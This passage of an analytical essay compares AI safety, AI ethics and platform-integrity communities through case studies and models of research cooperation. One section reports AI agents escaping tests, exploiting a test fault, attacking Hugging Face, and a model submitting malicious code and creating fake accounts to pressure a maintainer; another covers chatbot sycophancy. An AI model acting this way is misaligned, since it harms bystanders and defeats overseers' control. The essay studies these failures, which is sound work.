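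Wrongful arrests continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, while Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, list fourteen. Both counts are minimums, because a case can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail from June 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. According to Yu and Wessler, the Maryland police had not told the court that their lead came from face recognition. Her case was added to the list about five years after she was jailed.

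Better software would not have prevented all of these arrests. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance video showed that the suspect was not. Under a later settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up.

British police already knew that their facial recognition software was biased. The software compares pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs, scores how similar the faces are, and reports pairs above a threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a government-commissioned review told police chiefs in September 2024 that the system produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold,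 which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month. These figures do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, so it is unclear how much the fairer setting hindered investigations.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), one of the regulators that handle discrimination, learned of the bias more than a year after the police. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that the office had heard about the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the police and the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. The following March, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home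 secretary, in a letter titled *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police forces were still using the old algorithm and whether they had to keep its replacement at the settings where tests had found no significant bias.

Little knowledge was lost between research communities in this case. The ethics researchers built on the biometrics specialists' work, and NIST then ran a much larger test. The findings reached the people in charge, but they preferred to have the extra leads.

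### Sexual images made without consent

Journalists and victims named this failure. In December 2017 the reporter Samantha Cole described a Reddit user who put actresses' faces into pornographic videos, and his username, "deepfakes", became the word for the technique. It took some skill then, but image generators later made it easy. Those generators were trained on enormous collections of pictures that nobody had looked through.

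Ethics researchers were among the first to examine those collections. In October 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images that the German nonprofit LAION had gathered from the web, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. The next year LAION released LAION-5B, more than ten times larger, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

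Birhane and colleagues had shown that the curation was poor, but checking for images of child abuse required other methods. Possessing such images is a crime, so a researcher cannot just open suspicious files. Integrity staff had long avoided this problem by comparing files' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known images. Fortune (2023) reports that in September 2023 a researcher alerted David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, to worrying keywords in the captions of a public dataset. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he checked LAION-5B with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, searched for pictures that resembled the matches, and had outside organisations verify the results. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which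 1,008 were confirmed.

That is fewer than one image in a million. Nobody knows how much these pictures helped image generators produce new abuse material, and Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Thiel, presents their contribution only as a concern. A generator may also combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Removing the known images was necessary but could not have solved the whole problem.

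Fortune quoted an assessment that "AI enthusiasts" with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset. Platforms had used PhotoDNA since about 2009. If a child safety specialist had worked with LAION from the start, a PhotoDNA scan before release could have found many of the images, though Microsoft restricts access to the tool and a small nonprofit might have struggled to get it.

Soon after Thiel published his results, LAION took its collections offline. It later re-released LAION-5B with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reported. Nobody could recall the models that developers had already trained. Thiel advised websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion and criticised Civitai, a site for sharing image models, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). In 2024 Civitai, Stability AI, OpenAI and several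 other companies, but not Elon Musk's xAI, promised to follow principles for preventing AI-made abuse images, according to *Trust & Safety* by the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. The nonprofit had arranged these commitments with the child protection organisation Thorn.

In late December 2025, people on X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics analysed a week of posts that mentioned Grok and found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated around three million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*).

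Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the group examined 20,000 of 4.6 million posts, and classed 65% of the images as sexualised and 0.5% as likely to show children. The estimate of 23,000 such images of children therefore rests on about 100 examples, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The group did not check whether the people shown had consented, so three million is not a count of victims. Even the lowest plausible figures amount to more abuse than human reviewers could handle. Kelley and colleagues recall a day in 2023 when one viral meme led to a million reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports. The clearinghouse coped because software could group the copies, which would not work for a million different generated images.

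Several reports suggest that xAI's managers had heard warnings. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) says that the company embraced sexual material to attract more users and ignored warnings from its own staff. A CNN report published by KEYT says that xAI's safety team, already small, lost several people in the weeks before the episode. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. No court has yet tested that allegation.

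Britain's online regulator acted quickly but found a gap in the law. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could investigate pictures that users shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography and services where users interact with each other, so a private exchange with a chatbot may fall outside it. Parliament had written the law mainly for the problems that integrity staff deal with. A new law against creating or requesting such images took effect on 6 February.

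The European Union went further and banned the software from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that nobody may now sell or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that makes child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but a fine is only useful if the authorities can find whoever runs the site.

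### Chatbots that agree too readily

Ethical worries about this failure are almost as old as chatbots. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could type to it in private. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind included over-reliance in a survey of the ethical risks of language models, because people who treat a chatbot as human may trust it too much.

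Safety researchers measured a likely cause, sycophancy. Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported in December 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's political opinions back to them. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five leading chatbots across four kinds of task. They traced it partly to training, because the people who rated answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. These tests used short exchanges on topics such as poems and factual questions, and none involved a person in distress.

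Integrity staff were the ones with experience of users in distress. Since 2017 Facebook has used software to look for posts that suggest someone may be suicidal, and has passed them to trained reviewers who can alert the emergency services. Instagram banned graphic pictures of self-harm in 2019, after the father of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had died in 2017, said the platform had helped to kill her. But this experience was with material that users showed one another and that friends could report, and friends don't see a user's private conversations with a chatbot.

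On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas, and three days later the company began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The results of the company's usual tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

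So OpenAI overlooked a failure that researchers in its own field had measured two years earlier. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had also published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. The trial could not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, but it gave OpenAI a good reason to test for flattery.

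The lawsuits concern a wider problem than one bad update. Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update came out. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. If the parents are right, the company could detect the danger but had no procedure like Facebook's for passing such cases to a trained person. Integrity staff knew about such procedures and could have shared that knowledge. But human review of private conversations is intrusive, and many people confide in a chatbot because nobody else is listening.

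In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations. In October it estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot made worse, and such rare events are hard for software to count accurately. OpenAI also said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians about improving the chatbot's responses. Most of them presumably belonged to none of the three communities.

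### Agents that left their tests

Safety researchers had long expected this failure. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed at length how people might confine such a system and how confinement might fail. Reward hacking, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016, was a more practical version of the idea.

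These predictions were general, without dates or technical details. A minor example appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI tested its model o1 on a computer security exercise. Part of the exercise was broken, and the model used a fault in the test setup to finish the task. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that it had elements of the power-seeking that theorists had described. The first more serious case became public almost two years later.

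The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents followed in July 2026. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute also had a failure while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks. Testers often remove safeguards to learn what a model could do without them, but this makes it more important to contain the test.

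The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

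OpenAI had another incident in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both measures address a danger that safety researchers had written about for more than a decade.

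The incidents confirm that capable agents sometimes behave as these researchers predicted, so anyone who dismissed the whole idea as science fiction was wrong about the behaviour. The incidents do not show how likely a catastrophe is, since in each case people found out and stopped the model.

Communities further from this failure also had something useful to say. People who deal with online abuse know fake accounts well, and there was a close human precedent. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that someone had spent years gaining control of XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software, helped by accounts that pressed its tired volunteer maintainer to share the work. An ethics researcher would probably have pointed out that the maintainer in the institute's test had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Committees that review research on people routinely ask about bystanders.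 Either expert might have argued for a stronger barrier around the test, but an ordinary security engineer could have done so too.

### How much of this was due to division

If these failures happened because the three communities did not talk to each other, the people who could have prevented each failure should have lacked some knowledge that another community had. The table lists the LAION dataset and Grok separately because they differ on this point.

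| Failure | Early warning | Main measurement | Who could act | Did they know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors in face recognition | Biometrics researchers, 2012 | NIST, 2019 | Software makers and police | Yes, in Britain from September 2024 at the latest |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Ethics researchers, 2021, about pornography | An integrity researcher, 2023 | LAION and the developers who used its data | Probably not |
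| Undressing by Grok | Journalists and victims, 2017 | Campaign and research groups, January 2026 | xAI | Yes, according to former staff and press reports |
| Flattering chatbots | Ethics researchers, 2021 | Safety researchers, 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI and other makers | Partly |
| Agents leaving tests | Safety researchers, 2008 | Companies and the UK institute, 2024 to 2026 | The same companies and institute | Yes, in general terms |

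Only the LAION case fits well. Ethics researchers had published a warning and integrity staff had the right tool, but a tip brought the two together only after developers had trained models on the data. The chatbot case fits in part. OpenAI had access to the research on sycophancy but seems to have lacked the practice, common on large platforms, of sending a flagged message to someone trained to respond.

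Division between these communities explains the other cases poorly. British police chiefs already had the test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all employ safety researchers who took the predictions about agents seriously, so ridicule from outside ethics researchers cannot explain why the barriers were weak.

Commercial pressure accounts for more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked amid the same quarrels between experts as xAI and had access to the same published research, but none of them had a flood of digitally undressed pictures like Grok's that winter. Something particular to xAI must therefore have mattered, most likely its push for users and its dislike of restrictions. The comparison is not perfect, because Grok posted its pictures on a public social network, where outsiders could count them, and abuse of a rival's private app would have been harder to see. In OpenAI's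 case, the commercial motive was less crude. A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval tends to get one that gives answers that please them, even if nobody there wants to harm anyone.

Speed made some of these failures worse. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update although some testers had doubts, and a few more weeks might have been enough to test those doubts properly. In the summer of 2026, companies were giving agents longer and more independent tasks while still improving the barriers around those agents. But speed doesn't explain what the British police did, because they had used face recognition on custody photographs since 2014 and had no product to sell. They wanted leads, and a biased system gave them more.

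Weak law is the cause that most of the cases share. The Joint Committee on Human Rights quotes the policing minister describing the British rules on face recognition as "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Ofcom could not investigate the Grok app's creation of illegal pictures. No law required OpenAI to test for sycophancy before a release. TNW reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU's AI Act exempts tests of unreleased agents. Weak law mattered less in the LAION case, because possessing child abuse images was already a crime and the people who built the dataset apparently did not know it contained links to them.

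Division could still have done harm indirectly. Legislators who hear one list of dangers from safety researchers, another from ethics researchers and almost nothing from integrity staff may write a law that misses a product such as a chatbot, which belongs on all three lists. Rival experts may also find it harder to jointly pressure a company. Both effects are plausible, but these histories cannot confirm them because none includes a united group of experts facing the same companies.

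Four cases also cannot give a rate. They were chosen to span all three communities, and each became public, so they leave out failures that nobody has noticed. They also leave out successes. If a fraud investigator and an alignment researcher at a company fixed a dangerous fault together before release, there would be no lawsuit, leak or official inquiry from which to reconstruct what they did.

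## Whether the communities should merge, ally or stay apart

If the AI safety, AI ethics and platform integrity communities merged, they would share their knowledge but probably also their blind spots. For example, a fraud investigator and an alignment researcher who work together every day may catch faults that neither would catch alone, but they may also come to look in the same places and overlook what one of them would otherwise have noticed. Staying apart would let the communities search more widely, though they could miss faults that only their combined knowledge would reveal. They could also form an alliance, in which each keeps its own methods and joins the others for particular purposes.

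### Why some researchers should use the weaker method

The case for separation has a mathematical basis. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it.

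Kitcher's model assumes that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If *n* people use a method, it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the best the method could do with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. For simplicity, Kitcher also assumed that the two methods cannot both work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to put on the stronger method is

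*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Some researchers should therefore use the weaker method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This condition holds when there are many researchers, when extra people help quickly, or when the methods are not too unequal.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, a stronger method with *p* = 0.6, a weaker one with *p* = 0.3, and *k* = 0.1. The community succeeds 60% of the time if everyone uses the stronger method, and 89% of the time if 47 people switch to the weaker one.

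Kitcher showed that ambition can produce a similar division without anyone ordering researchers to switch, because a researcher who wants a prize has a reason to leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors. In the example, prize-seekers would settle at 68 and 32, which also gives a success rate of about 89%. So although the separate credit systems in AI safety and AI ethics discourage people from writing papers together, they may also keep more lines of research going.

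Ambition doesn't always lead researchers to switch methods, though. Some methods produce almost nothing until enough people use them, so no researcher gains by switching alone. Kitcher's solution was for a laboratory head to change direction and bring the graduate students along. A foundation can also move a group of researchers at once by paying for a whole institute, as donors did for MIRI and DAIR.

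Kitcher assumed that all the researchers want the same thing and can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds it. This assumption fits AI best when the communities study the same failure in different ways, as they do with flattering chatbots, and fits badly when they disagree about what counts as a failure. Dividing labour between biased hiring software and loss of control means choosing between problems, and Kitcher's formula does not measure how much each problem matters.

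### Whether researchers can share too much

Researchers who use different methods usually read each other's results, so one mistaken result can mislead many of them. This happened in research on stomach ulcers. Some nineteenth-century doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 an American specialist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. His study was careful and widely read, and most researchers gave up on the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

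*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) used computer simulations to study this kind of mistake. Simulated doctors choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know that. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then sees their own results and those of certain colleagues. If an unlucky run makes the new treatment look bad to everyone, they all abandon it, and no further evidence arrives to correct them. When each doctor hears from only two neighbours, bad luck spreads less easily. Zollman found that such sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

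Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the advantage of sparse contact usually disappeared. Originally, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and to zero at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less from sparse contact. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, those who shared everything reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Those who heard only from two neighbours always reached it, but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

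Limited communication therefore helps only when the question is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each new batch of data is small. Experiments with human subjects partly support this. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews several in which groups sometimes solved difficult search problems better when their members saw less of one another's work.

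Some questions about AI seem hard in this sense. Nobody has much data on whether a much more capable system would resist control, and an early consensus either way could stop people from investigating. By contrast, NIST could test face recognition on millions of photographs, so keeping those results from other researchers would only have delayed everyone. Delay is also harmful when companies replace their AI systems every few months. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that such simple models match real research communities only loosely, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

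A field has better ways to avoid a premature consensus than withholding results. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that some researchers keep exploring the less promising option, and that a field demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. They also cite work that found well-connected groups did better when some members merely pushed the answer they preferred. That finding matters in a field where companies pay for much of the research.

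Staying apart has another disadvantage. Several of the models that Zollman reviewed in 2025 produce polarised groups, whose members trust one another and distrust outsiders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), when information travels slowly, a solution one group has found may stay unknown to the rest for a long time.

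### A worked example with three communities

Suppose each of the three communities has a 0.4 chance of finding a particular failure. If they search independently, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one finds it with probability 0.784. If they all search in exactly the same way, they succeed or fail together, so the probability that at least one finds it is 0.4.

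Other failures can be found only when two particular communities combine what they know. Suppose each has its part of the answer with probability 0.4. If they always talk, they find the failure with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they talk one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.016.

| Arrangement | Failure that one community can find | Failure that needs two |
|---|---|---|
| Search independently, talk one time in ten | 0.784 | 0.016 |
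| Search identically, always talk | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Search independently, always talk | 0.784 | 0.16 |

A merged community whose members always talked but searched identically would find more failures than three isolated communities only if more than about 73% of failures required combined knowledge to find. Communities that search independently and talk constantly do at least as well as the others in both columns, but this may be hard to sustain because people who talk constantly tend to pick up each other's habits. If a fifth of failures require knowledge from two communities, constant talk raises the overall chance of discovery by about three percentage points. That gain disappears if talking makes the communities search identically more than about 9% of the time.

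These figures rest on strong assumptions: all three communities are equally able, their successes are independent unless they search identically, talking takes no time, and a merged community keeps both kinds of expertise. But the communities study products from the same few companies, so their searches overlap and 0.784 is too high. The example also counts every failure as equally serious and leaves out false alarms.

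Some failures, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B, need two communities to address them. In their 2021 survey of language model risks, Weidinger and colleagues noted that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measures only toxicity would think such a method had worked, and if another team measured only bias, it might not know what had caused the problem.

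Getting better at finding failures changes little when the people in charge already know about them, as British police chiefs did. In such cases, the main argument for an alliance is that united experts might put more pressure on those in charge to fix the failures.

### Four ways to deal with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement between AI safety and AI ethics. They used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how closely each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, then assigned each paper to a mode based on its scores.

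| Mode | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Main danger | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the dispute alone | Protects technical work from politics | Stereotypes go unchallenged | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share venues but keep separate agendas | Broad coalitions | Problems between the fields go unstudied | 72 |
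| Critical bridging | Map disagreements and build something together | Joint methods and proposals | Hides real conflicts or weakens criticism | 59 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% versus 0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to bridge the fields (2.14% versus 1.19%) and also to mention ethics without engaging with it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores also put a paper in that category if it had no reason to mention the other field. A paper on making image classifiers more robust, for example, may have no reason to discuss ethics. The 95.4% of papers in the category therefore do not show that most researchers are avoiding each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked only 100 of these papers by hand, so the model that scored them could have missed dozens of bridging papers.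 When their own scores disagreed with the model's, they read its reasoning and sometimes changed their minds, which makes the final agreement look better than it would in an independent check.

The small group of bridging papers is better evidence of where cooperation works. About 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. They typically used a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to study an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. None of them dealt with robustness against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. The two fields therefore overlap much more on values than on engineering, although the conflict between toxicity filters and fairness is partly an engineering problem.

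Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the communities work together on particular problems without trying to unite or to merge their philosophies. Their suggestions include a joint account of what tests of AI systems can prove, since papers from both fields complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. They also suggest research on how failures can occur in many AI systems at once, for instance because the systems share components. They found only six papers on this across the three rarer modes.

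### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects work together on policies they both support, even if for different reasons. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose supporters had very different religions and politics. Stix and Maas think the approach suits urgent matters where the underlying disagreements can't be settled soon.

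For example, both groups might want limits on AI tools that let governments manipulate what citizens see. One group would be concerned about surveillance and privacy today, while the other would fear that a future government could make its own values permanent. Stix and Maas also suggest joint work on military AI, disinformation, and when researchers should withhold findings that others could misuse.

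They believe that experts have more influence when they act together. In their main example, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, which prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Their contrasting example is nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated subject to two irreconcilable positions. A few chosen cases cannot prove the general claim, and the missile treaty had other causes, including the cost of an arms race.

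Stix and Maas themselves name three drawbacks of such an agreement. It may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And a carelessly made one may rest on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. They do not want the communities to merge, and think diversity is generally good for a science.

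People can also agree on measures without campaigning together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute and DAIR wanted several of the same measures but published opposing statements.

### The campaign against a ban on state AI laws

Two years later, many of the same groups took the same side against a common threat. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of AI companies, testified against this provision. The youth organisation Encode, an ally of the Future of Life Institute, campaigned against it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. Child safety groups, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected.

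In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exceptions for laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Opponents argued that the exceptions were too weak, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

This is probably the clearest success for an alliance that included both AI safety and AI ethics groups, but those groups cannot take all the credit. Governors wanted to protect their states' powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians. It was also easy for groups to agree for different reasons, since they could defend the states' right to pass laws without agreeing on which laws to pass.

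The victory did not last long. In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to pass a ban, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department set up a task force for this in January 2026. The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, but the federal law it proposed would leave state protections for children in place. This exception could divide the coalition by giving child safety groups what they want while leaving discrimination laws exposed. States have continued to legislate, and a complete ban could have blocked the 16 chatbot laws passed in 2026.

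### Joint organisations

A permanent organisation can give people a reason to keep working together after a campaign's vote is over. One example is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose name refers to both communities. Its first conference, held in Paris in February 2025 just before an international summit on AI, ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The call had little visible effect on the summit, where Vance spoke out against safety worries.

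The second conference, in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to an enthusiastic Forbes article, *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. DFKI, a German AI research centre, helped organise a workshop there on collaboration between disciplines. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* reports that speakers on ethics and human rights included Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and a representative of the human rights group WITNESS.

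The association's most useful achievement may be its published proceedings. IASEAI's website lists 58 items, including papers dated July 2026 on subjects as different as privacy in language models and which household chores people want robots to do. Researchers who work across the divide can now earn a publication for it, which addresses one of the main obstacles to writing papers together. But if safety and ethics researchers publish side by side without responding to each other's work, the shared volume would be an example of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence.

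Large technology companies founded an older joint body, the Partnership on AI, in 2016, and it soon admitted members as different as Human Rights Watch and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In November 2020 it released the AI Incident Database, which researchers from every community now use. The digital rights group Access Now had resigned the month before, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. A joint body with company members can evidently build a shared resource without influencing those companies' products.

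### Exchange between trust and safety and AI teams

The integrity community plays little part in most of these alliances, and its members deal with AI developers mainly through their jobs. Some of this contact has produced safeguards. For example, the child safety commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human arranged in 2024 called for developers to check their training data for abuse images, as platforms had long done with uploads.

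In September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts. If its software detects that a teenager may be in danger, trained reviewers look at the case and can alert the parents. This procedure covers only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. It resembles Facebook's procedure for suicidal posts, but public records do not show whether integrity staff proposed it, and the lawsuit may have mattered more than any advice they gave.

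AI companies also share knowledge with platform integrity teams. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that classifies posts according to a platform's written rules. OpenAI worked on it with ROOST, a nonprofit that provides open safety tools. Staff can change a rule by rewriting a sentence, without retraining the model, which greatly helps small platforms that could never afford their own classifier. The tool helps moderators do their existing job, but it does not give them a say in what an AI company releases.

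### How an alliance can weaken criticism

Critics of bridging the communities fear that cooperation makes experts easier to ignore. A joint statement usually contains only what every signatory accepts. If a safety researcher wants a test before release and an ethics researcher thinks nobody should build the product, their joint statement will probably include only the test. Bioethics committees similarly dropped theologians' larger questions and kept only the part they could use. Companies can also adopt the language of both communities without changing their methods or products.

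Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging might sometimes dilute meaningful AI governance, and that confrontation may be more useful when it does. Kasirzadeh works at Google DeepMind, which has more to gain from polite critics than from hostile ones. That is a reason to check the argument for bridging, but it does not refute it.

Confrontation can work, as the improvements after *Gender Shades* suggest. Some confrontational papers also make arguments that deserve an answer, such as that warnings about loss of control assume abilities many deployed systems lack. In 2022 this was a strong objection to much of the talk about AI. The agents that escaped their tests in 2026 have weakened it for the most capable systems, but it still applies to plenty of hiring and welfare software that doesn't work. A joint paper that avoided the dispute would have been less useful than either side's best argument.

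The danger of an alliance depends on what its members must give up. Groups that opposed the ban on state laws remained free to criticise one another, because they had promised only to oppose the ban. A researcher who relies on a joint organisation for a salary or access to unreleased models has more to lose. Joint projects can reduce this risk if each side writes down in advance what result would prove it wrong and keeps the right to publish its own conclusions. For example, an ethics group and a company's alignment team could test a model together and publish separate reports on whether it should be released.
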